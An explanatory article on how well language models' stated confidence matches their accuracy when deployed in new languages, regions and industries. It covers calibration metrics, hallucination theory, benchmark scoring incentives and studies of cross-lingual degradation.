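# Calibration of language models in unfamiliar market segments, and how far grounding, uncertainty signals and human review repair it

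## What calibration means, and what a new market segment changes

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose a language model (a program that learns from a large body of text to produce new text) attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers. If eighty are correct, a user can trust the 80% figure. Companies rely on such figures when they let software answer without human review, and customers rely on how confident the answers sound. A company usually tests its system on existing customers, and the results are weak evidence of how well calibrated the system will be for a new group.

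In the 2026 tax season, a Canadian business owner brought an accountant a tax-planning technique that an AI tool had suggested. The owner was fairly confident that it would work. In CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*, the accountant recalls asking to see the exchange and finding that the guidance clearly concerned US tax rules, which do not apply to a Canadian resident. The client had not noticed. The tool was general-purpose, but it behaved like an assistant tuned for American taxpayers and then offered in Canada. The same answer in the same tone might have been correct for an American.

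A *market segment* is a group of users or uses with its own kind of queries. It can be defined by language, region, industry, product or customer type. The *home segment* is the one on which a company tuned and tested its system before offering it elsewhere. Queries are *out-of-distribution* when they are unlike the model's training data, or unlike the data used to check its confidence. A query can be out-of-distribution in one sense but not the other. For example, Canadian tax law may be common in the training text but absent from the company's tests.

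### What differs in a new segment

The most visible difference is in the queries. For example, British users mention "Universal Credit" and Americans mention their "W-2", two cues on the checklist in *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models answer information-seeking questions. People may also write in another language, or ask about products that customers in the home market never buy. The correct answer can stay the same even when the query changes. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) compares decision models on 2,000 everyday requests in both English and Portuguese. These are language models tuned to return a probability for each option they receive, so that software can act on it. Each request has the same intent and options in both languages, so a difference in accuracy comes from the language.

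In other cases, the same query has a different correct answer in the new segment. A customer of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, asked its chatbot how to replace the plug on an extension cord and got six steps, according to Internet Retailing's *Bunnings addresses ‘illegal advice’ from its AI chatbot*. The customer was in Queensland, where only a licensed electrician may do that work. The Electrical Safety Office (2024), the state's regulator, lists this job among those to leave to a professional. Bunnings responded by referring all requests about electrical, plumbing or other licensed work to a tradesperson, and put a notice above the chat box. That rule is sensible, but it only covers subjects that someone has already identified.

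*CrossLex* (2026) builds a test on such differences. It covers 55 legal issues under the law of China, California and Germany. Its templates for wrong options include confusing the jurisdictions and substituting another jurisdiction's rule.

Users who take their local rules for granted often don't name their country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, sent seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Chinese, with no country named. Without further instruction, the models often compared several countries or stayed general. When told to give a single answer, they assumed US rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. The prompts are bare noun phrases and probably not much like real requests for help.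 Still, a company that wants its assistant to be direct may well give it a similar instruction, which removes the hedging that would have warned customers in other countries that the answer might not apply to them.

The third difference is how rare the needed facts were in training. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) set each of 100 everyday legal problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked three leading models of late 2024 for an applicable law and a summary of it. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the actual provisions and found errors in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Those figures include small slips, such as a reference to the wrong subsection. The rates for serious errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%.

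The prompt named the city, so no model had to guess the country. Accuracy seems to depend on how much text exists about each law. Responses for Sydney that cited Australia's federal employment act were wrong 39% of the time, while those that cited the New South Wales state tenancy act were wrong all 32 times. Curran and colleagues could not inspect the training data and offer the amount of text only as a plausible explanation. They also note that the Los Angeles responses drew on just 37 different laws, against 78 for London, so the grouping of California's law into a few large codes may account for part of the gap. It cannot fully explain the differences between cities, because Sydney, with 62 laws, did worse than London.

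These differences need different repairs. Naming the country might have helped the Canadian taxpayer, but it did not help a tenant in Sydney.

Researchers rarely use the commercial term "market segment" and instead measure its components: language, region, subject and product category. Expanding into a new segment tends to change several of these at once. A retailer entering Quebec, for example, faces a different language, different consumer law and different product names. A result about any one component is therefore only a rough guide to the segment as a whole.

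### Confidence and its measures

*Confidence* is a number that a system attaches to an answer as the probability that it is correct. The model may state it in words, or software may compute it from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. Write $c_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A system is calibrated when, for every value $c$,

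$$P(a = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

This is a statement about groups of answers. As Brom stresses, it says nothing about any single one.

*Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus accuracy, when that difference is positive. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to state their confidence on six sets of English questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, an overconfidence of nine points. For a new segment, how confidence changes with difficulty matters more than this average. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the margin narrowed from 20 years to one, the true probability fell 82 points, from 92.0% to 9.6%, while the stated probability fell only 46 points, from 80.5% to 34.2%. If a new segment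 is simply harder, confidence would probably fall too little there as well.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into groups $b$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

The *Brier score* skips the grouping and averages the squared distance between each confidence and its outcome:

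$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - a_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Brom uses a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all the options, so the values are not interchangeable. If an answer has a true probability $p$ of being correct, the expected Brier score is lowest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

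*Discrimination* is a separate property: how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

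A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ten invented answers are enough to work all of this by hand.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
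| 10 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |

Mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.6, so overconfidence is 0.15. Four of the five answers with confidence 0.9 are correct, a gap of 0.1. Two of the five with confidence 0.6 are correct, a gap of 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The last column adds up to 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225. For AUROC, the six correct and four wrong answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

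In practice, ten answers are far too few. ECE comes out too high when groups are small, and it also depends on how the answers are grouped. Brom uses 15 equal bands, while Michael and colleagues use ten, plus an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. ECE values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Suppose a system assigns a confidence of 0.6 to all ten answers, and six are correct. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, and nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Another system assigns 0.99 to the six correct answers and 0.98 to the four wrong ones. It ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its mean confidence is 0.986 against an accuracy of 0.6, so its ECE is about 0.39. This second system is badly miscalibrated but easy to repair, since a threshold between 0.98 and 0.99 separates right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling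 cannot help the first system rank its answers, because they all have the same confidence. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, and it is lower, and therefore better, for the first system (0.24 against 0.38), even though that system cannot rank its answers.

When the segment changes, one of the two properties can also get worse while the other does not. Brom cites a study by Fadli and colleagues that tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on Indonesian regional languages. Calibration error did not grow, but the ranking of errors got worse, which a team tracking only ECE would have missed.

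### How two segments cancel out

Measuring calibration across all customers can hide errors within each segment. Suppose a system states 80% confidence in every answer and serves two segments with equal traffic. If 90% of its answers are correct in the first segment and 70% in the second, pooled accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, and pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the stated confidence is ten points too low in the first segment and ten points too high in the second. Customers in the second segment get 30 wrong answers per 100, while the stated confidence implies 20.

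Let $w$ be the weaker segment's share of traffic. Pooled accuracy is then $0.9 - 0.2w$. When that segment grows to 80% of traffic, pooled accuracy falls to 74% and the system becomes six points overconfident overall, although the model and its accuracy in each segment have not changed. The opposite case is worse. Just after a launch, with the new segment at 5% of traffic, pooled accuracy is 89% and the system looks nine points underconfident. A team that responded by raising the stated confidence to 89% would make the system nineteen points overconfident for the new customers.

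Real models show the same effect. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, measured the calibration of Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-65B on a multiple-choice exam of 57 subjects. The ECE for the whole exam was lower than for most single subjects, because overconfidence in some subjects offset underconfidence in others. For one mixture of five subjects, the pooled ECE was 0.02, while the ECE for virology alone was 250% higher. Small samples probably inflate the single-subject figures somewhat, but Li and colleagues report that the finding holds on a second dataset with larger samples, covering ten genres of text in fifteen languages. The stricter standard, that confidence should match accuracy within every group and at every level of confidence, is called *multicalibration*.

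### From a number to a decision

A *threshold* is the confidence above which a system accepts an answer without further checks. *Coverage* is the share of queries whose answers it accepts automatically. *Abstention* means declining to answer. With a threshold of 0.8, the system in the table accepts answers 1 to 5. Its coverage is 50%, and 80% of the accepted answers are correct. Two of the five answers it holds back are also correct, so a reviewer would check them unnecessarily.

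Where to put the threshold depends on costs. Let $C_e$ be the cost of a wrong answer that goes out and $C_r$ the cost of a review. Accepting an answer at confidence $c$ carries an expected cost of $(1-c)\,C_e$, which is less than the cost of a review when

$$c > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

If a wrong answer costs as much as five reviews, the threshold is 0.8. The formula assumes calibration, but in the table the accepted answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are correct only 80% of the time. At that accuracy, accepting an answer has the same expected cost as reviewing it, so the ten points of overconfidence eliminate the expected savings from automation.

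The remedies for a new segment apply to a query in sequence. When the Canadian's tax question reaches a company that uses all of them, the system first retrieves documents, which may or may not include Canadian ones, and the model writes an answer from them. The system then produces an *uncertainty signal*, which is any output meant to show how likely the answer is to be wrong. Confidence is the most common kind. Software compares the signal with the threshold. If the answer passes, the customer gets it. Otherwise the system abstains, or the answer waits at a *review gate* until a person approves, corrects or rejects it. Each step depends on the ones before it. If the retrieved pages describe US law and confidence is still above the threshold, the answer goes to the customer and the reviewer never sees it.

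## Why a model gives confident answers where it knows little

A confidence threshold can stop a wrong answer only if the model assigns that answer low confidence, and several stages of a chat model's training make this less likely. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, often by rewarding the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Pretraining mostly explains why a model produces false answers. Post-training helps to explain why it gives them instead of declining to answer, and why it assigns them such high confidence.

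### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday, so a model that has not seen it can only guess.

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), examines how often a good predictor will make up such facts. Its example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where and when. Suppose the training text contains a million statements like this, and 200,000 of them give a fact that appears nowhere else. A fact that appeared once could easily not have appeared at all, so the number of facts seen once indicates how much the text missed. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing,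 the chance that the next true statement gives a new fact is roughly the share of statements whose fact appears only once, here 20%.

A model that predicts this text well must therefore keep about 20% of its probability for statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of those are true, and there are far more false lunches than true ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. When the same model generates text, about one in five of its statements of this kind is false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of $n$ training documents,

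$$\text{false statements} \;\ge\; \text{once-seen share} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $F$ is the number of true facts of the kind in question and $H$ the number of plausible falsehoods. For a million statements the last term is only 0.007. The term before it is tiny for lunches, but for birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, it is 0.82, and the bound becomes useless.

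In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues close this gap with a more general argument, which compares writing a correct text with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given text is correct. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Any language model can act as a judge by accepting a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejecting it otherwise. The judge's test is half training text and half errors picked at random from $E$.

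Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a fraction $a$ of the errors. Each of those has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model itself generates them with a total probability of at least $a$. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects a fraction $b$ of the genuine text. If the model matches the training text well, it places about $b$ of its own probability below the line too, give or take a mismatch $\delta$. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, and the rest is errors. The judge's overall rate of misjudgement is $(a+b)/2$, so adding the two parts gives

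$$\text{generation errors} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misjudgements} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Anything that makes correct text hard to tell from incorrect text therefore also makes a model generate errors. The cause can be missing facts or a model poorly suited to the task. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts them reliably. For arbitrary facts, the share seen only once in training again sets the minimum error rate. This version of the result includes questions and "I don't know" answers, and the term that made the earlier bound uninformative for birthdays shrinks to 2/364. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in training, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a procedure that comes close to this rate, so the bound is nearly exact in their setting.

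That setting assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the questions come from the same distribution as those in training, and that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. Errors in the text would raise the floor. Dependence between facts could lower it, because a model can often infer one province's rule from another's. The same kind of inference may also explain why a customer is wrongly given the neighbouring province's rule.

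"Calibrated" in these papers describes the model's distribution over text, not the confidence that a threshold uses. Statements that the model generates with a certain probability should make up, on average, that share of natural text. Pretraining pushes towards this, because if scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down improved its predictions, training would already have done so. A model can have this property and still report 95% confidence in a false date. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave suggest that it spread its probability over many dates, but a customer who asks once sees only one. The theorems therefore explain false answers, but do little to explain why a model would call them nearly certain.

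Applying these theorems to a thinly documented market segment is an inference, and it is shaky in places. Models consistently got the New South Wales tenancy act wrong, although it is probably on many websites. Kalai and Vempala point out that titles of published articles also appear in many places, so inventing them is not statistically necessary, and they suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The same may be true of errors about local statutes. The floor applies more naturally to details that one page records, such as a regional product code or a branch's returns policy. Even there, the guarantee weakens as the sample shrinks. For a segment with 1,000 statements, $7/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.22, which cancels out a once-seen share of 20%. According to both papers, errors should increase when questions differ from the training text, but neither theorem covers that case.

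Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim, in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, that every computable model must hallucinate. They list all computable models and construct a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. But the proof counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it also differs from the correct answer, so the proof doesn't show that a system allowed to decline must give false answers. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a system that combines a table of known answers with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Such a system is miscalibrated as a model of text, but that need not matter to a company that cares whether the system's stated confidence is accurate.

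### Scoring that rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while declining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, on which "I don't know" may still score below an answer that contains a made-up fact. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and model versions, so a version that guesses has an advantage.

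A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip.) An answer at 60% then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should decline. An answer at 80% scores 0.2 on average and is worth giving.

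This is another form of the cost rule for thresholds. Suppose a wrong answer costs as much as five reviews. Compared with sending the answer to review, a correct automatic answer saves the cost of one review, and a wrong one adds the cost of four. The penalty is therefore 4 and the threshold is 0.8, as before.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a habit of answering everything looks harmless wherever the model knows a lot. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in its home segment and 60% of the time in a new one. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, answering every question earns an average of 0.6 points per question in the home segment and loses 0.6 in the new one. Measured by plain accuracy, the score would only fall from 90% to 60%, and declining to answer could only lower it further.

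*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, adds an experiment with four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The models answered the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. In one condition, each model answered every question twice and declined to respond if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so a developer who judged by accuracy would reject the method. When the instructions stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, the same method gave the better score for every model at every penalty for errors.

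The models declined more often as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. Without the double-checking, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were correct.

The experiment shows that benchmark scores give developers an incentive to build models that answer, but it does not measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from those scores. Developers also have other reasons to want a model that answers, since customers may not like one that keeps declining to answer. SimpleQA's questions are hard by design, so the negative scores may not recur on everyday queries. Guessing also does not by itself explain high stated confidence, because a model could guess and then report 10%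 confidence.

### What tuning does to confidence

Pretrained models often have well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, show that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely after it. Developers usually add two things in post-training, either of which might worsen calibration: *instruction tuning*, which trains the model to respond to requests, and a *chat template*, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant.

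To separate them, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 57 subjects. They tested each model before instruction tuning, after it but without the template, and after it with the template. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

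| Version of the model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Tuning made the models slightly more accurate and much worse calibrated, and the template added a little to both effects. The rise in ECE varied widely between models, so tuning recipes evidently matter. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model. These figures cover the probabilities of all four options, so they are not comparable with figures for the chosen answer alone. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite one mechanism from work by Leng and colleagues, in which the automatic graders used in reinforcement learning can give higher scores to confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct.

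Their second experiment varied who had supposedly given the answer. They showed each model a question and one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had written it, or in the user's turn. The model then rated how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for every option, so most of the answers attributed to the model were wrong, and many were ones it would not have chosen.

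The models gave higher confidence to answers that appeared to be their own. The average gap was 15.8 points when confidence was measured by the probability of the word "true", 18.1 points by a stated percentage, and 26.8 points by a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The paper's headline figure of up to 26% comes from the verbal scale. The gap was largest for some wrong answers, which the models rated near zero when a user gave them and at up to 60% when they appeared to be the models' own. The four options exclude one another, so their confidence values should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared to be the models' own, and to more than 100% even when the answers came from a user.

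The gap also appeared on school mathematics problems when the models had generated the answers themselves. It averaged 10 to 20 points, and calibration was again worse for answers in the assistant's turn. This result addresses a possible objection to tests that assign a model a bad option as its own answer. In normal use, a model picks the option it considers most likely, so it has good reason to rate its own answer higher, and assigning it a bad option artificially breaks that link. A smaller problem is that one prompt asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the gap may reflect phrasing as well as position.

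GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, had gaps of 8 to 22 points. The effect is the opposite of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers. It also suggests a correction that requires no retraining. A company can present the model's draft as a user's answer before asking for a confidence figure, which reduced calibration error in the tests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not compare languages, regions or industries, so it is unknown how much the correction helps in a new segment.

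### A signal of ignorance that loses out

Several studies have found that models have some information about what they do not know. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a set of questions, half of which were unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

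Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among openings that lead to an answer and subtracted the highest score among openings that lead to the model saying it doesn't know. A positive difference means the model is about to answer, and the difference predicted the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Yet it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

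To find out why, they attached an adjustable gate to each internal component and trained the gates to widen the separation between the two kinds of question. About 5% of the components mattered for the decision. Those that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later ones. Whether a model went on to give an unsupported answer or correctly abstain, its preference for answering built up through the first 80% of the network. When it abstained, that preference then dropped sharply. When the researchers amplified the answer-promoting components tenfold, the models almost stopped declining answerable questions. Even when they amplified the abstention-promoting components a thousandfold, the models still gave many unsupported answers.

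These models also declined 32% of the questions they could have answered, so they erred in both directions. A small classifier trained on labelled examples to read the same internal components raised the share of correct decisions about whether to answer from 69% to 81% and cut needless refusals to 13%. The models therefore contained more information about which questions were answerable than their behaviour reflected, and developers can try to use it, for example with training that rewards abstention.

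For a new market segment, the main limitation is that Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions without a supportable answer. They explicitly set aside wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one the model gave to the Canadian's tax question. A model may well detect that a passage lacks a date and still have no internal sign that it is applying the wrong country's law. The main experiments also used fairly small models, though the classifier improved decisions in two larger ones, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

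### Difficulty and noisy confidence

Some of the overconfidence in a new segment would occur even if training had no flaws. Suppose half of a system's queries are easy, with 95% answered correctly, and half are hard, with 55% answered correctly, and the system labels three-quarters of each kind correctly. Its answers are then correct for 85% of the queries it labels easy, because a quarter of those are really hard, and for 65% of the queries it labels hard. If it reports these figures as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated across all queries, but its confidence on the hard ones averages 70%, 15 points above its accuracy on them.

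The system correctly classifies three quarters of the hard queries as hard and reports 65% confidence on them. It classifies the rest as easy and reports 85%. Its average confidence on hard queries is therefore 70%, but its accuracy is 55%. On easy queries it is underconfident by 15 points, with 80% confidence and 95% accuracy. A company that moved this system into a segment with only hard queries would find it 15 points overconfident, although the system had not changed.

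Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect* and have documented it in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues found it in language models too, in a preregistered study of eleven models. The models were overconfident by nine points on average, but the gap varied widely between tests. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and when judging whether a given answer was made up. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The average therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers included.

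Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death, varying only the person's age and sex and the permitted margin of error to isolate the effect of difficulty. As the margin narrowed, the models' stated confidence fell too little. Their statistical explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy directly, while confidence is a noisy estimate of accuracy and so changes less. The noisier the estimate, the larger this effect should be.

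The differences between models support that reading. For the five *reasoning* models, which work through a problem at length before answering, stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94, and ECE was 0.037. For the six ordinary chat models, the correlation was 0.48 and ECE was 0.150, even though their guesses were almost as good. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty, using a slope where 0 means that confidence fully follows difficulty and values near 1 mean that it hardly responds. The slope averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small, older chat model, had a slope of 0.996, and its confidence averaged 80% however hard the question was.

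Reasoning may not fully explain the difference between the groups, because the chat group included several smaller or older models. The groups also overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study classes as a chat model, had a slope of 0.19, lower than the 0.33 of the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4. The models' training data may also have included the official US life tables on which the task is based.

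A larger doubt is whether the good result would carry over to a new segment. Anyone can see from a life-expectancy question that guessing within one year is harder than guessing within twenty. But a tenancy question from Sydney looks much like one from Los Angeles, and nothing in its wording shows that the model has seen less text about the answer. Michael and colleagues mention such "unknown unknowns", relevant knowledge that a system lacks without any sign of the gap, as a separate source of overconfidence. A model that reasons carefully about the difficulty evident in a question may still be overconfident for this reason.

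## How much calibration degrades when the language, region or industry changes

When the questions stay the same and only the language changes, models usually lose a few points of accuracy, and their confidence falls by about half as much. Calibration can get far worse when the questions concern local facts, though the evidence is thinner. Results by industry are incomplete and inconsistent.

### The same requests in fourteen languages

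In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open-weight decision models on 17 types of task, such as recognising what a request is for, choosing a software tool and spotting harmful messages. They compared results on 1,880 English items with results on the same items in 13 other languages. All 25 models were less accurate in each of those languages than in English. On average, accuracy fell 3.5 points, while confidence fell 1.8. Confidence exceeded accuracy by only 0.4 points in English, so most of the overconfidence in the other languages arose when the language changed.

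The weakness predates decision models. Du and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that uncertainty estimates degrade when the data change, and two 2020 papers that found the same for language models' calibration and for systems that abstain when unsure.

A gap of less than two points sounds harmless, but it matters more once a threshold depends on it. For each model, Du and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which the accepted English answers were 95% correct, then applied it unchanged to the other languages. The accepted answers were 92.6% correct on average and 90.0% correct in Tamil. Coverage in Tamil did fall, from 86% to 80%, so the threshold caught some of the extra errors. Applied to 1,000 queries, the average rates give roughly these numbers:

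| | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 862 | 43 | 138 |
| Tamil, English threshold | 800 | 80 | 200 |
| Tamil, its own threshold | 600 | 30 | 400 |

A threshold chosen for Tamil restores 95% accuracy, but it holds back nearly three times as many answers as in English. Across all 13 languages, coverage falls from 85% to 73%. More answers are held back partly because more are wrong. Confidence also separates correct answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.853 in Tamil against 0.895 for the same items in English, so the threshold has to reject more correct answers to exclude the wrong ones.

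Setting a new threshold requires items with known answers in the new language. Over 200 random draws, accuracy on the remaining items averaged 93.7% with 50 labelled items, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. Fifty items fall short because the lowest threshold that reaches 95% in a small sample often does so by luck. A company draws only one sample, so its accuracy could fall further below 95% than these averages.

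The same labelled items can correct the confidence figures. *Temperature scaling* divides a model's scores for the options by one fixed number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. This makes all its answers less confident or all of them more confident. Fitting the temperature on 500 items per language reduced ECE from 0.041 to 0.029, but fitting it on 50 brought no improvement on average. A temperature fitted on English turned 2.7 points of overconfidence in the other languages into 2.1 points of underconfidence.

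ECE can be misleading about how much calibration degrades. When Du and colleagues calculated it for each type of task and averaged the results, it rose from 0.072 in English to 0.095 in Tamil. When they calculated it over all items together, it was 0.052 in English and averaged 0.041 in the other languages. The models therefore looked better calibrated outside English, probably because opposite errors on different tasks cancelled out.

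### Which models and tasks hold up

Which model a company picks matters little in most of the languages but a great deal in Tamil. The main cause of the difference in Tamil is the *base model*, the general-purpose model that a developer starts from. The eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17, most of them built on Gemma 4, lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer published a model on each base, and the Qwen3.8 version lost 15.0 points while the Gemma 4 version lost 3.0.

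Even before tuning for decisions, Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 points in Tamil and Gemma 4 lost 3.9. Training can repair part of this loss. When Du and colleagues tuned Qwen3.8 on 24,000 English items, it lost 19.6 points in Tamil. Replacing 2,000 of those items with Tamil ones reduced the loss to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. Other training methods may reduce the loss further. Qwen3.5, an older base model, lost 16.3 points in Tamil when untuned, but the two published decision models built on it lost only 4.6 on average. Their developers have not disclosed the training data, and Du and colleagues could not match the result.

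Models that share a base lose similar amounts of accuracy outside English, but their overconfidence grows by considerably different amounts. A good base model therefore does not guarantee that confidence will fall with accuracy, and a company would have to check the calibration of the specific model it plans to use. The public leaderboard for decision models cannot replace that check, because all its tests are in English. One model ranked 17th there had the highest accuracy across the 14 languages, and its overconfidence grew by only 0.1 points outside English, so the growth in overconfidence, though common, is evidently avoidable.

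On some tasks, calibration barely changes. Accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points on reasoning tasks, and neither changed much on sorting texts by topic. On recognising the intent behind a request, which is close to what a customer-service router does, accuracy fell by 5.5 points and confidence by 3.1. The largest drop was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell by 9.8 points and confidence by 4.0. The worst single mismatch was in Swahili safety tasks, where overconfidence grew by 11.6 points. A system that sorts messages by subject might work almost as well in a new language, while a filter in the same product might let through many more harmful messages than its confidence implies.

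These results come from fairly large models, with 26 to 57 billion parameters, at the top of one leaderboard. Each benchmark has at most 100 items per language, so the averages are much more reliable than the figure for any one task in one language.

### When the test itself is a translation

If a company without labelled Tamil queries has a language model translate its English test set, the new market will look easier than it is. About a fifth of the non-English items in the study were translations that Du and colleagues had produced this way. The models lost only 0.6 points of accuracy on those items, compared with 4.1 points on items that people had translated or written.

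The two groups contained different tasks and languages, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison on two benchmarks. All 25 models answered the same items in English, in a human translation and in a machine translation produced by a language model. Average accuracy was higher on the machine translation in all 23 pairs of benchmark and language, although the difference was statistically clear in only 12. In a Tamil reading-comprehension test, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English on the human translation and 6.2 points lower on the machine translation. Overconfidence was 3.9 points on the human translation and 0.6 on the machine translation. A company that tested only with the machine translation would therefore have missed more than half of the accuracy loss and most of the overconfidence.

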